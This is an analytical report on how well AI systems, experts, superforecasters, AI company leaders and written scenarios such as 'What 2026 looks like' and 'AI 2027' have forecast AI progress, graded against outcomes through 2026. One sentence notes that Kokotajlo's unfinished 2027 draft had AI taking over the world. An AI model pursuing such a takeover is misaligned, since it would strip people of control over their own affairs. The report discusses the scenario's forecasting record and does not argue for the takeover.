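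The institute runs ForecastBench, a contest in which AI systems answer new questions every two weeks. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey published in February 2026 that asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. Superforecasters expected this by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033.

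The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several systems were already statistically level with the superforecasters. The best was from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one 41% of the time. This means only that the test found no clear difference, and the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

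Direct competition produced similar results. The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest that lasts about four months, with questions such as whether an American state would restrict data centres. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The Hindustan Times reported that an AI won on 5 September and that others came second and fifth. The winning AI's sole developer had spent less than 150 hours on it.

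These systems read far more than a person can. For one cup question, a system made by the company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in Telling the Future, puts AI close to human performance but treats the cup results as exhibitions rather than strict tests. The forecaster who wrote it works with Preseen and had doubted AI a year earlier.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores on ForecastBench come from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. They normally work in teams and revise often, and both habits improve accuracy. The AI systems have also answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. The company's *What ForecastBench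 Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the resolved questions are disproportionately those with the shortest forecasting periods.

The company has an obvious commercial interest, but its objections are reasonable. Metaculus collects new human forecasts for its comparisons, and its professional forecasters beat AI in every quarterly contest that Good Judgment cites. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

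Good Judgment also asks whether the systems just copy the market. ForecastBench gives entrants the current price for each market question, which is in effect the crowd's probability, and GPT-4.5's answers correlated with those prices at 0.994. Dominus (2026) checked this in *The Copier Line*, using 423,396 forecasts. Someone who submitted the price they saw would have scored 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. Cassi's system scored 76.6, and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6. So most of the systems did not improve on the market price, but the best one seems to have improved on it by about as much as the humans did. The evidence for this is weak, because no entry clearly beats the price after a correction for running 527 tests, and the humans' score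 covers only 57 market questions.

The best AI systems probably forecast ordinary questions that resolve within months about as well as a strong human forecaster working alone. Nobody has shown that they beat a good team. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI will never beat one by a meaningful margin on geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. The results so far are consistent with this prediction, but also with AI continuing to improve and soon passing the human level.

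Even if AI forecasts are only as accurate as human ones, they are cheaper and faster. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an answer in ten minutes. A government office that could never have afforded a panel of forecasters can now ask about every item on its agenda. Another company, Mantic, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

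But officials usually need **conditional forecasts**, which predict what will happen if someone takes a certain step. For example, if the aviation regulator allows drones to fly at night, how many parcels will they deliver? The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions around late 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers there told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind the best superforecasters a year later.

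A correct conditional forecast can also mislead people about cause and effect. The regulator might allow night flights only because drones had already become popular, in which case deliveries would be high, but not because of the new rule. To test whether AI can tell if a decision caused an outcome, the institute is using a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

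AI systems have no forecasting record yet on questions that take decades to resolve, and they seem to share the human tendency to underestimate AI progress. Telling a system to assume AI will advance quickly doesn't solve this. According to the researchers, the system then raises all its estimates about AI without working out the consequences.

Alexander asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and decided the question was too unusual for the systems to judge. He admits that he rejected their advice the first time it seriously challenged his view.

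## Policy staff and builders on the same questions: the expert panel of 2025 and 2026

None of the three forecasting contests compared builders with policy staff. The 2022 tournament included both but put them in the same group. In June 2025 its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which groups them separately. LEAP asks the same people about the future of AI roughly once a month for three years and records each person's type of work. It is the most direct test so far of the claim that builders can predict where technology is going and policy staff can't.

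### The members of the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three surveys, which 339 experts answered at least in part.

| Group | Members | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, and ten are among the 200 most-cited authors in AI |
| Industry staff | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
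| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| Policy staff | 119 | Most work at organisations such as Brookings, RAND and the Future of Life Institute |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Most earned the title in the US intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015 |
| Members of the public | 1,400 | Mostly people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies |

The computer scientists and the industry staff both count as builders. The institute found them by looking at citation counts, papers at leading conferences and the staff of companies that had trained large models. It then sorted everyone by current employer, so a professor who had moved to an AI company counted as industry staff.

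Each survey has five or six questions. For an event, panel members give a probability. For a quantity, they give a middle forecast, a low one that they think the true figure has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high one that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. They also write down their reasons. The institute pays experts $2,000 a year, with prizes for accuracy. The typical expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and superforecasters spend about twice as long.

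### How far the groups differed

Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff on 14 questions where the answer clearly showed how much AI progress a person expected. Many questions asked for low, middle and high forecasts for several dates, which made 68 forecasts in all. Comparing each of the six pairs of groups on every forecast gave 408 comparisons, of which 32, or 7.8%, showed a significant difference. At their 5% threshold, about 20 would look significant by chance even if all the groups thought alike. Murphy and colleagues concluded that the four groups largely predict similar futures.

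The 32 significant results are twelve more than chance would produce on average, but this excess means little because the comparisons are far from independent. Someone who gives a high forecast for 2027 will usually give a high one for 2030 too. Suppose the economists happened to include a few extra sceptics on one question, which asked for three forecasts for each of three dates. Comparing those nine forecasts with those of the other three groups could produce 27 significant results. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce 32 or more significant results only about once in a hundred times, which would be good evidence that the groups really differ somewhere. The total also covers all six pairs of groups, and only two of those pairs compare builders with policy staff.

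The small groups cause the opposite problem, since real differences can go unnoticed. Murphy and colleagues found a clear difference between experts and the public. If you pick one of each at random, the expert forecast faster progress about 58% of the time, leaving out ties. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey answered by 57 industry staff and 97 policy staff. If those two groups differed as much as experts and the public do, a test would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. So the panel is good evidence against a huge gap between builders and policy staff, but it could easily miss a moderate one.

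The policy members are also unusual because the institute invited research staff from the organisations that lead the discussion of AI policy, not legislators or ordinary officials. Two of the employers with the most members in the policy group are Epoch AI, which created the FrontierMath test that the panel has to forecast, and the Future of Life Institute, which noticed the gap in the European AI Act within four months of the first draft. People like this may match the builders because they read the same papers, so a minister's office might not do as well.

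The surveys narrow the gap further by giving everyone background information and past data before they answer. This is sensible in a forecasting project, but it removes one of the main advantages builders usually have, which is already knowing the latest results. The panel therefore mostly compares how well people reason from the same facts.

The panel also includes few of the builders with the most inside knowledge. Staff of the ten laboratories behind the largest models made up 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about the dangers of AI, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave some answers more weight to correct for both imbalances, and the overall forecasts hardly changed. But they ran the significance tests on the unweighted answers. Reweighting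 also can't recover what engineers who didn't answer know about unreleased models.

Members of the same profession often disagreed strongly, so someone choosing an adviser on AI would learn little about the adviser's views from their job title. When asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more. One expert saw a wide consensus that AI was evolving rapidly, while another called the survey's scenario of rapid progress "unhinged". Across the questions that measured both, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%.

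Superforecasters' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases. Where the two groups differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, the median expert expected driverless taxis to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. The exception was drug discovery, where superforecasters expected 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, and experts expected 25%.

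### The question about rapid progress

The panel's most quoted result came from a question that the institute at first misreported. The survey described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, it outperforms any human software engineer, finds new cures for cancer and writes Pulitzer-worthy novels. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

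Instead of that chance, respondents had estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Readers of the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, pointed out that this is like estimating what share of the vote a candidate will win. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain the candidate will win.

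The two numbers can differ a lot. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. The expert thinks 80% of the panel will recognise it if it happens, and 15% will call the progress rapid even if it doesn't. The expert should then expect a share of 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%, more than twice the probability they gave. At least one panel member has admitted to answering with a plain probability instead, and others probably did the same, so nobody can work out what the 23% means.

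The institute corrected its announcement and its report, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will choose the rapid scenario. The institute had a good reason for the odd wording, since people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives it a result to score the forecasts against. A better survey would have asked experts for both the expected share of votes and the probability that the scenario comes true.

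Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a good deal of progress, including robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes. The survey offered no slower option. One of the report's authors replied that people expecting less could still choose the slow scenario as the best match. They could, but calling this much progress "slow" may have encouraged people to expect more. These objections don't affect the questions about test scores or working hours, or the comparison between groups on them.

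In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in clearer terms. It asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as AI that can do at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every office occupation better than a professional in the top tenth, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave a probability of 80%, with a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047.

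### The economic effects of AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a second study, recruited builders and policy staff separately and asked them about the American economy. Its respondents were 27 people from AI companies, 25 from policy institutes, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took them eight hours on average.

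Most of the analysis combines the industry and policy staff into one group of "AI experts", so it reveals little about how they differ. Separate results would not have helped much, because groups of 27 and 25 can reliably show only a very large difference. But the study does compare people who know AI with people who know economics. Participants forecast economic growth overall, and then forecast it again assuming a rapid scenario much like the panel's.

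| Group | Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | Yearly growth, 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups agree almost exactly about this decade, but disagree most about what very capable AI would do to the economy by mid-century. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, while one growing at 5.3% doubles in about 13. Karger and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement among individual experts concerned the economic effects of highly capable AI, rather than how soon it would arrive.

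The economists mostly justified their lower forecasts by pointing to slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity measurably. The economists also mentioned shortages of energy and computer chips, an ageing population and trade wars. A builder has no obvious advantage in judging any of these except perhaps the chips. The AI experts might still be right, because none of the economists' precedents could do research or write software. It will be a long time before anyone can score the mid-century forecasts.

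### What the panel expected and what happened

AI has already reached or passed several of the panel's capability forecasts. Many of the outcomes below come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review by the writer Benjamin Todd, a panel member since August 2025.

| Question | Asked in | Median expert forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Summer 2025 | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
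| LiveCodeBench Pro score, hard programming problems | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | August–September 2025 | 20% chance by 2030, 60% by 2040 | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 |

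The FrontierMath forecast was too slow by more than four years. Only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for the end of 2030, so by September 2026 AI had already exceeded the forecasts of most of the panel. The public did worse, with only 6% forecasting 90% or more.

Sources differ on the starting score for this test. Murphy and colleagues report a best score of 19% at the time of their survey, while Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports 24% for OpenAI's o3 at the end of 2024. Scores often vary with who runs a test and how much computation the model may use. This five-point difference hardly matters, because the forecast for 2030 was at least 19 points below the score in 2026.

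The panel could have done better with what people knew at the time. AI Digest's respondents had answered more than six months earlier, and their median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. Todd, who was more optimistic than most panel members, expected only 32% by the end of 2026.

Sources disagree more about LiveCodeBench Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, on the problems for the third quarter of 2025. Todd gives 53% by the end of 2025. The test's organisers change its problems over time, and a reader of the institute's post noted that the hard set had only 15. If so, 33% means five problems solved and 53% means eight. This makes the exact score unreliable, but even the lower figure equals what the median expert expected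 for 2030.

The third question used METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The best system's time horizon was 1.5 hours at the start of the survey. To reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, it would have to double about every seven months. To reach six hours, Todd's own forecast, it would have to double about every four months.

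On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Todd dates this to April, presumably because Anthropic had announced the model then. Whichever date is used, AI made most of the progress the experts had forecast for the rest of the year within weeks. In October, Todd judged that AI was on track to reach six hours by December.

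If AI has solved a Millennium problem, the median expert's 20% for 2030 earns a Brier score of (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. A quarter of the panel did far better, giving 50% or more. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027, and calls this forecast "woefully off". In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would succeed in mathematics, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

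Murphy and colleagues say they will compare the accuracy of experts and the public as questions resolve. The institute does not seem to have published separate scores for builders and policy staff. But the groups made similar forecasts, and the outcomes on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were far above the typical forecast, so the typical builder and the typical policy analyst were probably both wrong by years, and by similar amounts.

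Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most over the previous 18 months, and that experts did somewhat better. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same ranking for AI in its 2022 tournament. But superforecasters have since been catching up. When the institute repeated its first question about AI's effect on society nine months later, superforecasters raised their estimates about twice as much as experts did. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

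### Which underestimates are real

Todd, a panel member, chose the questions his review covers. He also has some interest in showing that progress was fast, because he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. He does list his own misses, and he describes his panel forecasts as rushed.

A more basic problem is that, in October 2026, a forecast for 2030 can already have proved too low but not yet too high. Even if a panel's forecasts for 2030 were balanced, the first failures anyone saw would nearly all be underestimates. Armstrong and Sotala had a similar problem in the opposite direction, because predictions of human-level AI that had already failed were bound to be overoptimistic. The four-year error on FrontierMath is too large to dismiss this way, but an early count of misses will make the panel look more biased than it is.

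Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. But the survey had given panel members a figure of 2% for late 2024, based on an early draft of a study. A later draft gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If these figures are comparable, the forecasters expected the share to double when it grew by about 40%, and their forecast was too low because the survey had given them the wrong starting point.

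Forecasts of revenue were too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers considered extreme, put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high. He and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by then, and he finds none so far.

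### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts runs much larger surveys of builders, questioning researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years.

For the question about labour, the survey told respondents to consider only what would be feasible, not what would be adopted. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person should also be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. The researchers may have pictured a list of separate chores when they read "tasks" and a whole surgeon or lawyer when they read "occupations".

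AI Impacts also varies the question by asking some researchers in which year the chance will reach 50%, and others what the chance will be after a given number of years, such as twenty. The second version tends to produce later dates. Someone with a firm forecast would answer both consistently, so the results suggest that many researchers form an estimate only when they see the question. When a minister quotes "the date AI researchers expect", that date depends partly on how the survey worded the question.

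The researchers' forecast about mathematics seems to have been far off, and the question's wording can't explain the error. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than a thousand of them when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium problem. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054 and that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

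The panel's forecast from summer 2025 was much closer. It gave a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040, which implies even odds by around 2037. Part of the difference arises because the panel's question also counted substantial help from AI, and part because AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad between the two surveys. But the researchers were the people closest to the technology, and they made the larger error, perhaps because someone who trains image classifiers has no special knowledge of how hard an open problem in mathematics is.

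### The leaders of the AI companies

The panel expected much slower progress than the people who run the leading AI companies did. Murphy and colleagues collected most of the predictions below. The prediction about code appears in *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of dated forecasts and their results.

| Leader | Made in | Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI is probably smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 | Missed |
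| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI is better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI arrives by January 2029 | Open |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | May 2025 | Unemployment may reach 10% to 20% in one to five years | Open, with no large effect so far |
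| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AGI arrives in five to ten years, perhaps nearer five | Open |

Todd concludes that these leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that a reader who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well. Their record is much better than that of the executives who promised driverless cars, but Todd's description is generous. A six-month prediction that comes true in eighteen months takes three times as long as predicted, and Simon and Newell's chess prediction took four times as long. A one-year delay matters less than a thirty-year delay to someone making plans, but nobody knows whether the leaders' five-year predictions will be late by one year or by ten.

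*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, is harsher. By August 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed, including Musk's about the end of 2025 and Amodei's about code. Five predictions chosen for the attention they drew are too few to rank anyone. One of the four misses is also disputable, because Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and many programmers were using them by the end of that year.

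Amodei's prediction about code was due by September 2025, and one panel member called it a "fantastic dud". Todd's rule would extend the deadline to September 2026, and whether the prediction came true by then depends on whose code Amodei meant. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The share seems to be much lower among programmers in general, since Claude Code was writing about 4% of the changes saved on GitHub in February 2026, and other tools would have to write far more than that to bring the total near 90%. Amodei runs an AI company, and may have assumed that programmers elsewhere used AI as much as the ones he sees every day.

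The leaders' predictions about capability have nevertheless been more accurate so far than the panel's. In March 2025 Anthropic told the American government that by 2027 AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including mathematics. That summer the median expert gave AI a 20% chance of even helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2030. Anthropic's prediction about mathematics now looks far closer to the truth. On jobs, the panel has been more accurate so far. Its median member expected American white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between 2025 and the end of 2030, slower than the past trend of 6.8% but far from Amodei's warning of mass unemployment, which could still come true by 2030.

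## Two descriptions of the future from 2021: one researcher's scenario and an intelligence report

Most of the expert panel's questions have not resolved yet. Two longer descriptions of the future, neither written by engineers, date from 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. One is a blog post by a former philosophy student. The other is an official report by American intelligence analysts, with help from several government departments and dozens of scholars.

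### A history of the years to 2026, written in advance

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) described the progress of AI year by year from 2022 to 2026. According to his own short biography, Kokotajlo had left a doctorate in philosophy to work at AI Impacts and then moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk. He joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance. So when he wrote the scenario, he was a domain expert who studied AI but didn't build it.

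The researcher began by writing a history of 2022. He then assumed it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year. He wanted to avoid the usual habit of choosing an ending and arranging the story to reach it.

He extended measured trends where they existed. To project the cost of training, he adapted a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, assuming progress would be about 50% faster than she expected. By 2025, better methods would cut the computation needed for a given model to a tenth of its 2020 level, and cheaper hardware would cut the price of each unit of computation to a tenth as well, so a model that would have cost $1 billion to train in 2020 would cost $10 million.

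There was no graph of what people would do with the models, so he reasoned from the technology. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that developers with a program that predicted text well would obviously train it to converse. Next they would let it write notes to itself while working out an answer, and then have several copies direct and check one another. He called such groups "bureaucracies", and developers now call them agent frameworks.

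| Claim in the scenario | Year | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies turn language models into chatbots | 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November | Right |
| A year or so of revenue covers the cost of training | 2023 | OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a year by December, and the largest models cost upwards of $100 million to train | Right |
| The largest training run takes about 5 × 10^25 operations | 2024 | xAI's Grok-2 took about 3 × 10^25 | Roughly right |
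| The US and China fight over chips with export controls | 2024 | They did, from late 2022 | Right, but late |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | The shortage got worse | Wrong |
| Developers improve answers by running models for longer | 2025 | OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 worked this way | Right |
| AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | Meta's Cicero did in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI | Right, but three years late |
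| AI assistants do useful paid work | 2026 | Coding agents do | Right |
| AI propaganda fills political news and changes people's views | 2024–2026 | Nobody has measured an effect on this scale | Mostly wrong |
| The internet splits into territories with separate ideologies | 2026 | It did not | Wrong |

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Jonny Spicer graded the scenario's claims about 2022 to 2024. Spicer found 35 claims and judged 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. (These figures are sums of the post's yearly results, because its printed totals contain an error.) Seven of the nine claims about 2022 were right, but only seven of the sixteen about 2024 were. Technical claims were more accurate than claims about society, and Kokotajlo tended to underestimate AI's capabilities.

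The grades are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition, and the claims include "The hype is building." Spicer also changed several grades after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo on another scenario. Graders can also disagree completely about a claim. Spicer thought the prediction that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 was one of the most impressive hits, but a year later Kokotajlo agreed with Collier that it had been a miss.

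Most of Kokotajlo's misses about society happened because he extended a political trend, much as he extended the technical ones, and the political trend reversed. In 2021 he thought that technology companies leaned left and were using their moderation rules to influence debate. He assumed that they would continue, that AI would make them better at it, and that conservatives would build their own internet in response. Instead the companies lost interest, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and some executives began supporting Donald Trump. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about propaganda but couldn't be sure, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

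Outside politics, he underestimated how long chip factories would take to build. He also imagined AI companions that would play video games with their users. He now thinks he should have estimated the cost, since processing a game's images is expensive and would bring in little extra revenue.

*What 2026 looks like* also ends before the most extreme part of Kokotajlo's story. He explained in a later comment that AI took over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027. His good score therefore covers only the less surprising part of what he expected.

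### What the intelligence analysts wrote

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* came out in March 2021, five months before Kokotajlo's post. The council produces long-range analysis for the US government and has published a report like this every four years since 1997, so that each administration has one early in its term.

To prepare the report, the National Intelligence Council examined earlier editions, commissioned research and collected comments on its drafts. Its analysts also consulted widely, talking to business leaders in Asia, civil society groups in Africa and high-school students in Washington. John Ikenberry, who studies international relations at Princeton, helped to lead workshops over three years. Most of the scholars the council thanks by name study international relations or particular regions, and few are technologists. But the analysts did consult technology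 leaders before choosing AI as one of three fields to examine closely.

The National Intelligence Council expected that by 2040 AI would benefit almost every aspect of life and transform almost all industries, creating some jobs and eliminating others. Authoritarian governments would probably use AI to monitor and even control their people. A chart showed spam filters, face recognition and driverless cars as steps in the progress of AI, and marked the arrival of AGI as "unclear". "Runaway AI" appeared once, in a list of unlikely disasters that included engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The technology chapter doesn't mention chatbots or language models, although OpenAI had described GPT-3 ten months before the report came out.

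Nobody will be able to score much of this, even in 2040. The prediction that AI will benefit almost every aspect of life is already true on a generous reading, but may never be true on a strict one. Other statements carried little risk of being wrong. The analysts thought that techniques for confusing AI systems were likely to emerge, but researchers already had them, and Steinhardt's contest that August included a test on images altered to fool AI. The claims about surveillance and about people working alongside machines look right so far, but the analysts gave no threshold, probability or date before 2040 for either.

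One of the few dated figures was an estimate, borrowed from others, that there would be 64 billion connected objects by 2025, up from 10 billion in 2018. Industry counts for 2025 are nearer 20 billion, though definitions vary. The analysts also sketched five scenarios for the world in 2040, from a revival of democracy to a split into self-sufficient blocs. They didn't give probabilities for the scenarios, and the short descriptions of them don't mention AI.

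The council's analysts said they were not offering a specific prediction, so it would be unfair to call their report a failed forecast. They wanted to prepare policymakers for many possible futures, and they covered population, climate and economics as well as technology, over nineteen years rather than Kokotajlo's five. But this breadth and caution made the report much less precise. An official who read both documents in 2021 would have learned from the council that AI was going to matter, but only Kokotajlo gave a reason to expect chatbots in 2022 and working agents by 2026. That would have been useful to the officials then amending the European AI Act.

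Both documents contain warnings about AI and public opinion. The analysts wrote that synthetic media "could" distort truth and destabilise societies, whereas Kokotajlo described AI propaganda as commonplace in 2024. Because the analysts said only that these harms might happen, events can't prove them wrong. Kokotajlo was mostly wrong, but his claim was definite enough for him to later find the assumption that had failed.

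### AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* with Lifland, Scott Alexander and others. In this scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain fully automates its programming early in 2027 and has AI far beyond human ability by the end of that year. In a summary reposted by Manuel, the authors say they relied on trend extrapolation, war games and experts' comments, among other things.

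The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, grades the scenario by its pace. If the scenario has a figure reaching some level in twelve months and it takes sixteen, progress on it is at 75% of the predicted pace. In February 2026 the project put the overall pace at about 65%. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which it published in August, gives 70% to 90%. The result depends on the averaging method. In February, the mean of the 15 individual predictions was 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, so the project averaged by category instead.

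Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, which had the leading company's annual revenue reaching $18 billion by the end of 2025 and $55 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI's was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, and by Todd's account Anthropic had already passed $55 billion in September 2026. But AI has sped up AI research much less than the scenario requires, partly because its authors have lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Everything in the second half of the scenario depends on this speed-up, so the average pace makes the scenario look closer to events than it is.

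The authors also expected the Chinese government to bring the country's AI laboratories and computing power under central control by mid-2026. In August they wrote that they would probably have heard if this had happened, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. The scenario's technical claims about China were more accurate. It put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and one index of capabilities shows a gap of about four months, though the authors suspect the real gap is larger.

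They call public attention to AI their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase.

### Changes of date

The year in the title caused much confusion. It was the year the authors thought most likely, but a forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year and still give it only a 20% chance. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In January 2026, newspapers including *The Guardian* compared the old most likely year with a new median and so overstated the delay, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April figures below come from subtracting the shift of about a year and a half reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

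| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Over nine months, both men moved their dates later by several years or close to it. In the next three months they moved them earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Changes this large suggest that the trends don't determine the date very precisely, though it is good practice to revise a forecast on new evidence.

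In August their dates became slightly earlier again, and they published a simple model for an earlier milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The model assumes that the speed-up programmers get from AI, minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the excess over one doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a speed-up of twenty times:

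months to go = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21

This gives about May 2028. However, the starting value relies partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff, and METR's first trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge their own speed. With a starting value of 1.2, the higher figure from METR's second trial, the same formula gives 33 months, or about May 2029, though that trial probably understated the gain.

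The authors also decided in August that all their dates would assume progress as fast as technically feasible, so the forecasts will not have been wrong if a government slows AI development and the dates pass without the predicted events.

### One success among many scenarios

A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a scenario makes ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. Kokotajlo accepts this and sees scenarios as a supplement to ordinary probability forecasts. Writing out every step can show that an idea is more or less plausible than it sounded, and can raise questions nobody has asked. He considered what chatbots would say about their own feelings only because his story had reached a year in which millions of people would be asking them.

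A scenario written in chronological order can still be inconsistent. In the 2021 scenario, the largest models have about half a trillion parameters in 2023 and nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024, yet models already have trillions of parameters in 2025.

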